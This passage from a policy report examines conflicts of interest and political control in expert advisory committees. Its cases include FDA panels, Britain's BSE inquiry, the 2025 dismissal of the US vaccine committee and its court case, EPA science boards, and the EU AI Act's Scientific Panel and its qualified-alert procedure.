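This may explain part of the puzzle in the earlier study, which put all ties to the sponsor in one category and had very few of them. A specialist who advises five companies has less to lose by displeasing one of them. But the gap between 1.49 and 1.16 is too uncertain to conclude that ties to several companies are harmless. The more striking result, for advisory boards, suggests that rules based mainly on the amount of money, such as the $50,000 limit in the FDA's 2008 guidance, can miss the ties that matter most.

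Some of the members' ties are never made public. American rules distinguish a current financial interest, for which a member needs a waiver, from the appearance of a conflict, such as a close relationship with one of the companies involved. Xu, Emenanjo and colleagues (2017) studied apparent conflicts in *Association of Appearance of Conflicts of Interest With Voting Behavior*. Of the 385 meetings they reviewed, 27 per cent included at least one voting member with an apparent conflict, according to Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation.

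The FDA publishes waivers but not its authorisations for apparent conflicts. CSPI (2024), a consumer group that Lurie went on to lead, asked it to publish both. According to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), FDA officials say that federal ethics regulations generally forbid publishing the authorisations. Without them, researchers who rely on public disclosures may count members with apparent conflicts as having no ties, which would make any real difference between members with and without ties look smaller.

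### How often the FDA follows the advice

Biased advice does less harm if the agency ignores it. In *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) compared the votes at 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 with what the FDA then did. The FDA departed from the advice in 22 per cent of cases, and in three-quarters of those it was more restrictive than the committee had recommended. Such departures were more common when the committee was divided, but were not detectably related to members' conflicts of interest.

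The FDA was stricter than its advisers about letting products onto the market, but more lenient about products already on sale. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, quotes Zhang as saying that the FDA departed from the advice after 13 of 27 meetings on safety measures for products already on sale, and that in 12 of the 13 it failed to take a recommended measure within a year.

Two later studies found somewhat closer agreement. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) followed drug committees over 12 years. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covered a shorter period and separated permanent members from temporary ones.

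| Study | Votes compared | FDA action matched the vote | Time allowed for FDA action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 376, all products, 2008–2015 | 78% | One year |
| Daval and colleagues | 298, drugs, 2010–2021 | 88% | Until November 2022 |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | 88, drugs, 2017–2021 | 85% | One year |

Whether the FDA seems to disagree more with favourable or unfavourable votes depends on how long after the vote its decisions are counted. Daval and colleagues found that, a year after a vote on a new drug, the FDA had followed 85 per cent of the favourable votes and 88 per cent of the unfavourable ones. By November 2022 it had approved 97 per cent of the drugs with a favourable vote, but also a third of those with an unfavourable one. Many of these late approvals came years after the vote, when there may have been new evidence, so the FDA was not necessarily overruling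 its advisers. But it seldom asked the committee to review the new evidence.

The FDA may agree with its committees because their advice persuaded it, or because the members guessed what it was going to do anyway, so high agreement does not show that committees have much influence. Daval and colleagues add that the FDA might organise a committee to favour the decision it wants. The FDA also decides which drugs go to a committee, so an agreement rate of 88 per cent covers only the questions that it chose to ask. Drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, and an earlier study that they cite found that committees had reviewed more than half of the new drugs approved in 2010 but only 6 per cent of those approved in 2021.

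Half of the voters in Chaudhry and colleagues' study were temporary members, whom the FDA adds for a particular meeting. The FDA went against the majority of temporary members 11 times, and in nine of those cases the majority had favoured the product. It went against the majority of permanent members 17 times, ten of them when that majority had favoured the product. The numbers are small, and the FDA often needs specialists whom the standing committee lacks. Still, the Court of Justice's preference for standing groups in *D&A Pharma* looks more reasonable when an agency can replace half of the voters from one meeting to the next.

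### Patients, consumers and public speakers

Companies can also influence a meeting through people who do not vote. According to the trade publication PharmaVoice, Mass General Brigham researchers led by Leah Rand studied 1,481 public testimonies over nine years. Speakers disclosed a conflict of interest in 43 per cent of them, though the true share may be higher because disclosure is voluntary. Almost half of the speakers were patients or caregivers. Most testimonies (82 per cent) supported approval, and speakers with a conflict were 11 per cent more likely to support it than those without one.

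These conflicts are often modest, such as a plane ticket and a hotel room, and a patient who accepts them from a company may sincerely believe that the drug works. But a company has no reason to fly in a patient whom the drug did not help, and that patient may not be able to afford the trip. The committee therefore hears a selected sample, even if every speaker is honest. Zhang and colleagues found no link between public statements and whether the FDA departed from the committee's advice, but the statements could still have affected the advice itself.

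Most drug committees also include one representative of patients and one of consumers, who usually vote. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) traced the advocacy groups in which the representatives at 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022 were active. At 38 per cent of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group partly funded by drug companies. At 11 per cent, the funders included the sponsor of the drug under review. Many of these ties were not mentioned at the meeting. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties affected votes, but their findings weaken the idea that lay members balance experts with industry ties.

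### What GAO found in 2026

Congress asked GAO to examine how the FDA handles conflicts of interest, especially on opioid painkillers. GAO reviewed 17 meetings of the two committees that deal with these drugs, held between June 2018 and May 2025, for which the FDA had issued 496 invitations to members. Members missed a meeting because of a conflict 15 times, by their own choice or the FDA's. The agency granted one waiver, to a member with $25,000 to $50,000 of shares in two competing firms, and seven authorisations for apparent conflicts. These numbers were similar to those for the other drug committees GAO reviewed.

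GAO was more critical of the rules behind these decisions. In 2019 the FDA withdrew its public guidance on how it decides whether a member has a financial conflict and may still take part, planning to update it. By March 2026, more than 13 years after a law had required new guidance, the FDA had not published a replacement. It also did not explain how it judges guest speakers' conflicts. GAO recommended that the FDA set a timetable for the guidance, publish its method for committee members in the meantime, and publish its method for guest speakers. The health department agreed to all three recommendations.

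GAO did not judge whether the 15 exclusions and the single waiver were right. Without published criteria, outsiders can't judge this either. Few waivers could mean that few members had conflicts or that the FDA defined conflicts narrowly.

### Expertise against independence

The usual defence of members with ties is that the best specialists have them, because a company that wants a good trial hires people who know the disease. An independent review for the FDA concluded that committees without any conflicts would be expensive and slow to assemble, and perhaps impossible in some fields, according to The Tan Sheet's *Advisory Committees Free Of Conflicts May Be Unfeasible, FDA Review Says*. Lurie and colleagues give an example of how avoiding conflicts can deprive a committee of expertise. The committee that reviewed the diabetes drug muraglitazar had to consider whether it harmed the heart,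 but no cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only one had a conflict.

In 2007 Congress limited the number of conflict-of-interest waivers the FDA could grant, and in 2012 it removed the limit. Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform* reports that up to 24 per cent of committee seats were vacant in fiscal year 2012. The limit may have contributed to the vacancies, but agencies are also slow to fill seats for other reasons.

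The trade-off between expertise and independence seems real but smaller than its defenders suggest. In Lurie and colleagues' study, the share of appearances with a declared tie ranged from 10 per cent on the reproductive health committee to 51 per cent on the anaesthetics committee, and was 20 per cent or lower on seven of the 16 committees. On the FDA's vaccine committee, the conflict rate fell from 11 per cent in 2000 to zero in 2024, according to an analysis that PharmaVoice cites. Committees for common diseases can probably do without members who have close ties to a sponsor. For rare diseases, an agency could keep most of a conflicted specialist's knowledge by hearing them as a witness and leaving the vote to others.

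### Counting ties in Europe

European studies have mostly counted members' interests, because EFSA's opinions record minority views but not how each member voted. The best-known counts come from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against business influence on EU policy. In *Unhappy Meal* (2013), it classified more than half of EFSA's 209 panel scientists as having conflicts of interest. It repeated the count in 2017 and put the figure at 46 per cent.

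The group worked from the scientists' own public declarations. It counted consulting, research money and roles in industry-funded scientific bodies, including ties to companies anywhere in EFSA's field. EFSA replied that an interest is a conflict only if it bears on the work of the expert's own panel. A scientist on the animal health panel who had advised a sweetener manufacturer would therefore have a conflict by the campaigners' standard but not by EFSA's. EFSA has also argued that it would lose expertise it needs if it excluded everyone who had worked with industry.

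The campaigners' total includes ties that could hardly affect any opinion the expert helps to write. EFSA, in using a narrower test, assumes that money from one part of the food industry does not influence how a scientist sees the rest of it. The figures are useful for following one body over time under the same definition, but they do not show whether the panels' opinions were biased.

The number of conflicts found at the European Medicines Agency also depends on how a conflict is defined. *Requesting conflicts of interest declarations from the European Medicines Agency* examined the agency's main drug committee in 2012, 2013 and 2017. Between 39 and 44 per cent of members declared some interest, but the researchers classified only 14 to 18 per cent, five or six people each time, as having a conflict involving industry. One of them had recently worked on two schizophrenia drugs for Lundbeck,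 which had commented on the agency's guideline for testing such drugs.

### Why a correlation is not yet capture

Companies may hire advisers who already think well of their products, and this alone could produce a gap between the votes of advisers with and without ties. Suppose a field has 100 specialists, of whom fifty are enthusiasts who vote for 80 per cent of new drugs and fifty are sceptics who vote for 40 per cent. Companies hire nine enthusiasts and one sceptic, and the payments do not change how any of them vote. The ten with ties will vote yes 76 per cent of the time and the other 90 about 58 per cent. This gap is larger than the one Lurie and colleagues found.

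Researchers could separate the two explanations by following the same people over time to see whether their votes changed after a financial tie began. Under either explanation, regulators can expect a committee filled with people whom companies have hired to lean towards approval, but the choice of remedy depends more on which explanation is right. Making members give up their consulting work before a meeting would help if money had changed their views, but not if companies had picked people who already favoured approval.

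Capture also requires harm to the public, which a vote for a drug that works well does not cause. The vote studies do not compare the votes with how the drugs later performed. Sceptical members can also be wrong, and patients may suffer when a committee rejects a useful treatment.

### Why a null result does not rule it out

Comparing members at the same meeting cannot detect a bias that all of them share. If they all trained in hospitals where company-sponsored trials are normal, each might be ten percentage points more likely to vote yes, and the comparison would show no difference between them. A National Academies study of FDA committees treated intellectual bias as a separate problem that might be as important as money, and noted that the detailed federal restrictions cover only financial conflicts.

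Members also vote on the questions the FDA asks them. Gulfo, Briggeman and Gamie (2017), in *Product Approvability Recommendations from FDA Advisory Committees*, found that panels often gave no recommendation on whether the FDA should approve the product. A committee asked only whether a drug lowers blood pressure may vote yes unanimously without considering whether its side effects are acceptable, and a study of members' ties and votes would not detect that omission.

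The sponsor usually designs and pays for the main trials. FDA staff reanalyse the data, which protects the committee more than relying on the company's summary would, but they cannot analyse a comparison that the company chose not to make. This kind of informational capture might not be detectable in the votes.

Persuasion is also hard to detect in voting data. Kanter and Mankowitz quote the FDA's view that a member's main impact comes through the discussion. If a respected specialist with a tie persuades four colleagues who have none, all five vote the same way. The more persuasive the specialist is, the smaller the measured difference between members with and without ties.

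## Official inquiries and mass dismissals

Judges and official inquiries can examine more than a committee's votes, and they have examined two well-known breakdowns in expert advice. In Britain in the 1980s and 1990s, advisers on mad cow disease worked too closely with the ministry that had appointed them. In the United States in 2025, the health secretary dismissed an entire vaccine committee and chose a new one.

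### Mad cow disease

British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in November 1986. The disease spread through feed made partly from the remains of other cattle. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible for both the farming industry and food safety. In the first half of 1987 it restricted what its vets could tell outsiders about BSE, and it did not ask the government's chief medical officer for advice until March 1988.

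Ministers then set up a working party of four scientists under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist. None of the four specialised in diseases of this type. Officials from the agriculture and health ministries served as its secretaries and helped draft its report. At its first meeting, in June 1988, the group advised the government to destroy cattle with symptoms. At the time, farmers could still sell these animals for food.

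The harder question was whether people could catch BSE. The group reasoned from scrapie, a similar disease of sheep, which had existed for more than two centuries without any sign that it harmed people who ate mutton. In its February 1989 report, the group called it "most unlikely that BSE will have any implications for human health", but added that if this was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious". It wanted manufacturers to keep certain offal out of baby food but did not recommend the same for adults' food, although infected cattle can look healthy for years. Southwood said in 1996 that the group had considered a wider ban on cattle brains but had not expected the ministry to accept one.

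If that is right, the scientists left a safety measure out of their report because of a guess about politics, and readers could not have known. The omission did limited damage, because in June 1989 the government announced a ban on brains, spinal cord and some other offal in all human food, which took effect that November.

Ministers did more harm by repeatedly quoting the reassuring half of the conclusion without the warning. In May 1990 a cat died of a similar disease, which suggested that BSE could infect species that scrapie did not. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded by offering his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. The government had just created a standing committee, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), which did include specialists. In July it advised that everyone could eat British beef. Later that year it saw no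 need for stricter slaughterhouse rules, provided slaughterhouses followed the existing ones.

In 1995 inspectors on surprise visits found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses. On the advice of the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), the government stopped companies from stripping meat off cattle backbones by machine. In March 1996 SEAC told ministers that ten unusually young patients had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, and that the cattle disease BSE was the most likely cause. Ministers announced this on 20 March. The new disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

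### What the Phillips inquiry found

Lord Phillips, a senior judge, led the BSE Inquiry (2000) with June Bridgeman, a former civil servant, and the geneticist Malcolm Ferguson-Smith. Its remit was to judge the government's response by what was known at the time (Hansard, 2000), which reduced the risk of hindsight bias.

The inquiry concluded that most of the people involved came out of the affair with credit, a kinder verdict than many readers expected. It found that the ministry had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers, and that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk was remote. It also found that scientists had linked the new human disease to BSE as early as anyone could reasonably expect.

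The inquiry was more critical of how the government had obtained and used advice. It found that the working party had not explained its reasoning properly and had not been cautious enough about cattle that were infected but looked healthy. Officials then treated the working party's report as the final word when they should have reviewed it. Ministers also referred questions to scientists when the ministers could have settled them faster and better themselves. Just Food, a trade publication, reported that the inquiry blamed delays early in the epidemic on how slowly expert committees were appointed.

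The inquiry found that the campaign of reassurance was a mistake. It probably also weakened the offal ban. Officials had introduced the ban in case BSE could kill people, but they did not tell the people who had to carry it out that this was possible. Slaughterhouse workers who believed that beef was safe anyway had little reason to remove every piece of spinal cord, yet SEAC's advice depended on their doing so.

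These findings only partly support Jasanoff's view that a narrow group of experts misjudged a problem too complex for them. The working party was narrow and misjudged the risk, but its report contained the warning that ministers left out. Patrick van Zwanenberg and Erik Millstone judge the ministry more harshly than Phillips did. In *BSE: Risk, Science, and Governance* (2005), they argue that it used scientific advice as cover for decisions made largely to protect the beef trade and limit public spending. They and Phillips disagree mainly about motive. Advisers who depend on a ministry for their questions, their secretaries and much of their information can end up adopting its outlook without anyone intending it.

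The inquiry was thorough but slow. According to the Centre for Scientific Archives (2024), Phillips had already obtained a six-month extension by the time hearings opened in March 1998, and the report came out in October 2000, almost 14 years after vets had identified the disease. According to Just Food, Ferguson-Smith complained in 2001 that the officials handling that year's foot-and-mouth epidemic had overlooked the inquiry's recommendations. He feared the report's 16 volumes would become a "£26m doorstop".

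### How BSE led to EFSA

The same closeness existed in Brussels. The scientific committee that advised the European Commission on animal disease was attached to the Commission's agriculture department. In February 1997 a European Parliament committee of inquiry accused the Commission of putting the beef market before public health. It also found that British scientists and officials had so much influence over the veterinary committee's work on BSE that its advice tended to follow the British ministry's thinking.

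Under threat of a censure vote, the Commission moved its food and health committees to the department for consumer policy. In January 2000 it proposed a separate authority that would assess risks and tell the public about them, while the Commission and the governments continued to manage them. The authority became EFSA in 2002.

EFSA's design deals with some of what went wrong in Britain. Its panels do not have to consider what a farming ministry will accept, and its staff can correct a minister who quotes half a conclusion. But separating risk assessment from risk management does not help when scientists inside and outside government share the same wrong assumption, as most did about scrapie. Britain's Food Standards Agency, which opened in 2000, does both, but it is independent of the ministry that looks after farmers. The inquiry's evidence supports the British approach at least as well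 as the European one, because the ministry's conflicting duties caused more trouble than any mixing of assessment and management.

### The end of the old vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. Its votes have unusual legal force. According to the government's *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), Medicaid and most private insurers must cover the vaccines the committee recommends, and a federal programme for children buys vaccines from a list the committee draws up.

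On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. He said that conflicts of interest had turned the committee into a rubber stamp for new vaccines and that only replacing every member would restore public confidence. His department added that the Biden administration had appointed all 17, and that without the dismissals the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028.

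Kennedy named eight replacements two days later, without the usual months of vetting. They included a specialist in children's infectious diseases who had served on the committee before, but also a psychiatrist and a professor of operations management. Several had publicly criticised Covid-19 vaccines or vaccination policies. He appointed more members that September and the following January.

The main changes to the recommendations came from Kennedy and the CDC as well as from the new committee.

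| Date | Change | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | No Covid-19 vaccine recommendation for healthy children and pregnant women | Kennedy, without the committee |
| September 2025 | Covid-19 vaccination becomes an individual decision for everyone else | New committee |
| December 2025 | No universal hepatitis B dose at birth | New committee |
| January 2026 | Routine childhood recommendations cut from 17 to 11 | CDC, without the committee |

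Even after choosing the members, then, the administration made its largest change without asking them.

### What the courts did

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in July 2025 over the Covid-19 changes and amended their complaint several times as the policy changed, eventually adding the new appointments. On 16 March 2026, two days before the committee was due to meet, Judge Brian Murphy suspended the appointments of 13 members, all the votes of the new committee and the January schedule. He held that Kennedy had probably broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act's rule on balance and had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people, according to the Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). History of Vaccines reports that, by the judge's count, only about six of the 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines.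 He also found that the CDC should have consulted the committee before it cut the schedule.

The ruling was bolder than earlier ones on the same Act, since judges have usually let agencies decide what balance means. If Aaron Siri, a lawyer who supports Kennedy, is right, it also rested on a one-sided record. He complains in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that the Justice Department filed nothing about the members' careers, although they had plenty of relevant experience. He suspects that the department wasn't trying to win.

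At the end of April, the government appealed only the suspension of the 13 members, not the rulings on the votes or the schedule. In June it asked for a faster appeal, and the medical groups replied that the health department had itself stalled for months (Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*).

At the hearing on 6 October, the three appeal judges spent little time on vaccines. Chief Judge David Barron could not see what law had allowed Murphy to suspend the appointments. One possible basis was a power to "postpone the effective date" of an agency's action, but the members had already taken their seats, so there was nothing left to postpone. He also asked whom an improperly formed committee actually injures, since a federal court can only hear someone who has suffered an injury. Malone and Malone, in *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger*, describe how a colleague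 pressed the point. Judge William Kayatta asked whether the paediatricians would still have a case if the suspended members met and adopted exactly the policy the paediatricians wanted. Their lawyer said yes, because the committee would still be unbalanced. (Robert Malone is one of the people Kennedy appointed, so the article's comments are partisan, but the exchanges come from the transcript.)

Kayatta's question matters for every advisory committee. If only a bad recommendation counts as an injury, opponents of a badly chosen committee cannot sue over its membership until it has done some harm. The appeal was still undecided in mid-November.

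### States, doctors and insurers

Without waiting for the courts, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance in September 2025 to issue their own vaccine recommendations, and several north-eastern states set up a similar group. The American Academy of Pediatrics also published its own childhood schedule. In February 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states brought a separate lawsuit, which New York joined in the autumn (*Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers*, The Defender, the news outlet of Children's Health Defense, a campaign group Kennedy used to lead).

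Insurers' trade association also promised that, until the end of 2027, its members would keep covering all the vaccines the committee had recommended, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*. The promise is voluntary, and state laws only partly substitute for it because they do not apply to employers that insure their own staff. These employers cover about two-thirds of people with insurance through work.

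The replacements are also not bound by the rules that applied to ACIP. A medical society does not have to meet in public or balance its membership. The Defender points out that the American Academy of Pediatrics takes money from Pfizer, Moderna, Merck and Sanofi, all of which make vaccines. This funding does not make the academy's schedule wrong, and the schedule largely follows the CDC's pre-2025 recommendations. But someone worried about industry influence on ACIP has more reason to worry about a private body with corporate donors and no duty to debate in public.

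### EPA's advisers under three administrations

Kennedy's defenders say that presidents of both parties replace advisers. In *ACIP Goes Back to Court*, Malone and Malone give the example of EPA's two main scientific committees, the Science Advisory Board and the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee.

EPA head Scott Pruitt's 2017 order barring holders of EPA grants from the agency's advisory committees had already removed many academics. In 2018 his successor, Andrew Wheeler, disbanded a panel of about 20 specialists who were helping the clean air committee review the limit on fine soot. In March 2021 President Biden's EPA head, Michael Regan, dismissed all the members of the clean air committee and the Science Advisory Board, more than 40 people, and said he was restoring scientific integrity after his predecessors' interference. Dismissed advisers sued, arguing that the new committees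 were not fairly balanced, and lost. In January 2025, eight days after Donald Trump returned to office, EPA again dismissed the members of both committees.

Replacing a committee's members can change its advice, as happened with the soot limit. Most members of the clean air committee under the first Trump administration saw no need to tighten the annual limit of 12 micrograms per cubic metre, and EPA kept it in 2020. Regan's committee agreed unanimously that the limit was too weak, and most of its members wanted 8 to 10. Some new studies appeared between the two reviews, but not enough to explain such a large change in advice. EPA lowered the limit to 9 in 2024. In November 2025, under Trump, it asked a court to strike down the new limit.

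A 2019 meeting provides some evidence of which committee was closer to mainstream opinion. The members of the disbanded panel met on their own and recommended a range of 8 to 10. Wheeler had not chosen the participants and Regan had not yet taken office, but specialists who disagreed with the dismissal were more likely to attend.

Regan's dismissals differed somewhat from Kennedy's in that he asked for nominations, invited comments on the candidates and let the dismissed members reapply. He took almost three months to refill the smaller committee and about four to refill the larger one. But his precedent made it easier for the next administration to treat a full replacement as normal. A scientist thinking of joining either committee now has good reason to expect to leave when the presidency changes party.

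### The case for dismissal

Kennedy's complaint about conflicts was once well founded. An analysis of members' declarations found that the share of ACIP members reporting a conflict fell from 43 per cent in 2000 to 5 per cent by 2024. Kennedy relied on old evidence, including a congressional investigation from 2000 and an inspector general's report from 2009. The 2009 report found omissions in nearly all the disclosure forms it checked across the CDC's committees, but an incomplete form does not show that a member took money from a vaccine maker. Conflicts among a few members would also not have justified removing all 17.

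Siri makes a different complaint, that the old members were so committed to promoting vaccines that they neglected safety. Counts of financial ties can neither confirm nor refute this alleged shared bias. The complaint is a reasonable argument for adding sceptical members who know the field, but a weaker one for a committee on which, by the judge's count, most members had little experience of the subject.

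The democratic argument is stronger. An elected president appoints the health secretary, but nobody elects the vaccine committee, whose votes oblige insurers to spend money. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), decided less than three weeks after the dismissals, the Supreme Court upheld a similar arrangement for another health panel partly because the secretary can remove its members at will. European judges also said in *Pfizer* that experts have no democratic mandate.

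A secretary who disagrees with his experts can reject their advice openly, but he then has to give his own reasons and take responsibility for them. If he replaces the experts instead, he can present the same policy as the new experts' recommendation. The CDC's director adopts or rejects the committee's votes, which should have been a further check. In August 2025 the White House dismissed the director, Susan Monarez, who told senators that Kennedy had demanded she approve the committee's recommendations in advance. Kennedy denied it.

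*HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*, another article from The Defender, quotes Retsef Levi, one of the suspended members, who objected that a judge is not qualified to assess a scientist's qualifications. He has a point, and judges usually avoid such assessments for that reason. But somebody has to enforce a legal requirement for expertise, and the official who made the appointments is the person least likely to do so.

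Political control of advisers is a different danger from capture by industry, though an agency can suffer from both. Politically controlled advisers serve whoever appoints them, and their recommendations can hurt the companies their agency regulates, as happened here. Stricter conflict-of-interest rules don't protect against this. Pruitt and Kennedy both used such rules, or the language of them, to justify removing people. Fixed, overlapping terms would help, but only if the law also prevented officials from dismissing members without cause. ACIP's members already had overlapping terms, which is why Kennedy complained about having to wait until 2028. In Europe, no single minister can dismiss EFSA's panels, because they are appointed by a board on which every member state has a seat.

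### What the checks achieved

Britain had few adversarial checks on how its government handled BSE. It had no freedom of information law in force, and no court reviewed the offal rules as American judges reviewed the benzene limit. The microbiologist Richard Lacey warned in 1990 that people could catch BSE from beef, but a committee of MPs dismissed him. He was right about the danger, though his forecasts of deaths were far too high. The government corrected its reassurance about the safety of beef seven years after the Southwood report, because patients had started to die.

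American litigation was much faster. Judge Murphy's order came nine months after the dismissals, about three months after the hepatitis B vote and ten weeks after the cut to the childhood schedule. Roughly a million babies were born between the hepatitis B vote and the order, although many hospitals kept giving the dose. Congress neither restored the members nor changed the law, although Senator Bill Cassidy protested. Cassidy, a doctor whose support had helped Kennedy win confirmation, had told the Senate that Kennedy would maintain the committee's recommendations.

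It is too early to measure the effect on health. The country had 5,182 confirmed measles cases in 2026 by early November, the most since 1991, but Libnanews' *Rougeole* rightly warns against blaming Kennedy for all of them. The vaccination rate among children starting school had been falling since 2019–20, when it was 95.2 per cent, and was 92.4 per cent in 2025–26.

The lawsuit has so far protected the old recommendations but not the committee. None of the 17 dismissed members has returned, and ACIP has not met since December 2025. The government says it cannot safely appoint anyone while new members might end up back in court. But UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked* relays the view of experts interviewed by The Guardian that Kennedy could have made lawful appointments at any time. Siri, who is on the other side, says the same. The CDC did not ask for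 nominations until 30 October.

Meanwhile, new vaccines cannot get a recommendation. The FDA approved an mRNA flu vaccine from Moderna in August 2026 for people aged 50 and over, and one 63-year-old patient had to pay $40 for it because his insurer was not obliged to cover it. Insurers must cover a vaccine from the first plan year that starts at least a year after it is recommended. According to IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines*, a recommendation in December 2026 would require most plans to provide coverage from January 2028, but one in January 2027 would not require it until January 2029. The committee's next meeting is scheduled for 24 to 26 February 2027 (Jaxen, in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*), but it may still have no members by then.

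## Expert panels on AI in the European Union and internationally

A vaccine or pesticide normally reaches the market only after its maker has given a regulator years of test data, which ACIP or an EFSA panel can use as a starting point. Experts on AI usually have no such data. In the EU, a company can release a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, without prior approval. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission's AI Office supervises these models, and Article 68 provides for a Scientific Panel of independent experts to help it.

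The panel advises on which models pose systemic risks and helps develop ways to test them. National authorities can also ask it for help. Its most distinctive power is to issue a qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model.

### Who sits on the Scientific Panel

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules. The Commission appoints up to 60 panel members after an open call, for renewable two-year terms. Each EU country, and each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have at least one national on the panel if a qualified candidate applies, but none may have more than three. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these 30 countries, so people from elsewhere can hold at most 12 of 60 seats.

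The current panel is full, and 49 of its members come from those countries, according to the European Commission's published list. The other 11 include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, two Americans and two Britons. Most members work at universities. The quota probably leaves the panel with less expertise, because many specialists in testing advanced models work in the United States and Britain. It also gives every member state a reason to take the panel seriously.

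The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, run the secretariat. The secretariat manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation and, after consulting the chair, picks the members who work on each task. EFSA's panels are less closely tied to the Commission. In this respect the AI panel looks more like the Southwood working party on BSE, whose secretaries were also officials.

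Unlike members of an ordinary working party, the panel's members can start work on an alert or another task without a request. They also have some protection against a mass dismissal like the one at ACIP, because the Commission can dismiss a member only for breaking the rules, mainly those on independence and confidentiality. But all 60 members' terms end in mid-2028, and the Commission could then choose other people.

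### How a qualified alert works

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's test for systemic risk. The first ground could apply to a model that might help criminals attack hospital computers across Europe. For the second, the Act presumes that a model meets the test if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can decide that a model below that threshold has equivalent capabilities or impact.

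The member can start with published research. If at least three members ask, the chair may also have the secretariat organise a hearing with outsiders. Only a rapporteur, a member appointed to lead a task, can ask the AI Office for information from the company, and a third of the panel (20 of the 60 members) must authorise the request. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office has two weeks to decide. It can refuse, for instance to protect trade secrets, but must give its reasons.

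If the AI Office agrees, the Commission sends the company a formal request. Only the rapporteur and two contributors may see the answer, so the other 57 members would have to rely on them for some of the evidence when voting on the alert. This protects business secrets but loses much of the benefit of having 60 experts. EFSA, by contrast, publishes most of the studies that companies submit.

An alert needs votes from a majority of all members, which is 31, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If only 45 members vote, more than two-thirds of them must support the alert. The alert must identify the company and set out the facts and the reasons for the panel's suspicion.

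The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide what to do, or from receiving any further information it asks for. It can close the alert or take one of several measures after informing the AI Board, on which the member states sit. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, the Commission can escalate from demanding documents to testing the model, requiring the company to reduce the risk and, in serious cases, restricting the model's availability in the EU. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An alert can lead the Commission to designate a model as posing a systemic risk, which brings extra duties on risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

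The system is weakest when the AI Office decides not to act on an alert. The Office must give reasons for refusing a request for information, but the Regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert. The secretariat does not have to publish alerts either, unless they count as opinions or recommendations. The AI Office could dismiss a warning from 31 of its own experts without explaining why, whereas an American agency has to answer any significant comment from a member of the public. A court might still expect reasons, by analogy with *Pfizer*, but it is not obvious who could bring the case.

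Members also get no fee for alerts they prepare on their own initiative, because the Commission pays only for tasks the AI Office has requested. Dewatripont and Tirole's model would predict few alerts, though the North Carolina experiments suggest that members may prepare more than it predicts.

### Who counts as independent

The draft Regulation of October 2024 required candidates to be free of any conflict of interest. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), the final version narrowed this to independence from AI providers. During their term, members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The table shows how this rule would probably apply to some common ties.

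| Tie to an AI company | Does it bar someone from the panel? |
|---|---|
| Job during the term | Yes |
| Consulting contract during the term | Yes, if it could affect independence |
| Shares | Not automatically |
| Job that ended before the term | Not automatically |
| Company grant to the member's university | Probably not, because the university holds the contract |
| Job that starts after the term | No |

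Members must also declare any interest that could compromise, or reasonably appear to compromise, their independence, including relevant circumstances of close family members. The secretariat publishes these declarations, so outsiders can see which ties members have reported.

The Regulation's treatment of shares is hard to defend. It does not automatically exclude a member with €200,000 of shares in a developer, who would lose €10,000 if an alert cut the share price by 5 per cent. Yet the same member could lose the seat over a €500 consulting job. The panel's rules of procedure could require members with shares to abstain from a vote, but the Regulation does not.

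Past jobs are less clear-cut. Current members Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI and have since criticised it in public. Excluding everyone who once worked at an AI company would remove some of the few outsiders who know how these companies work.

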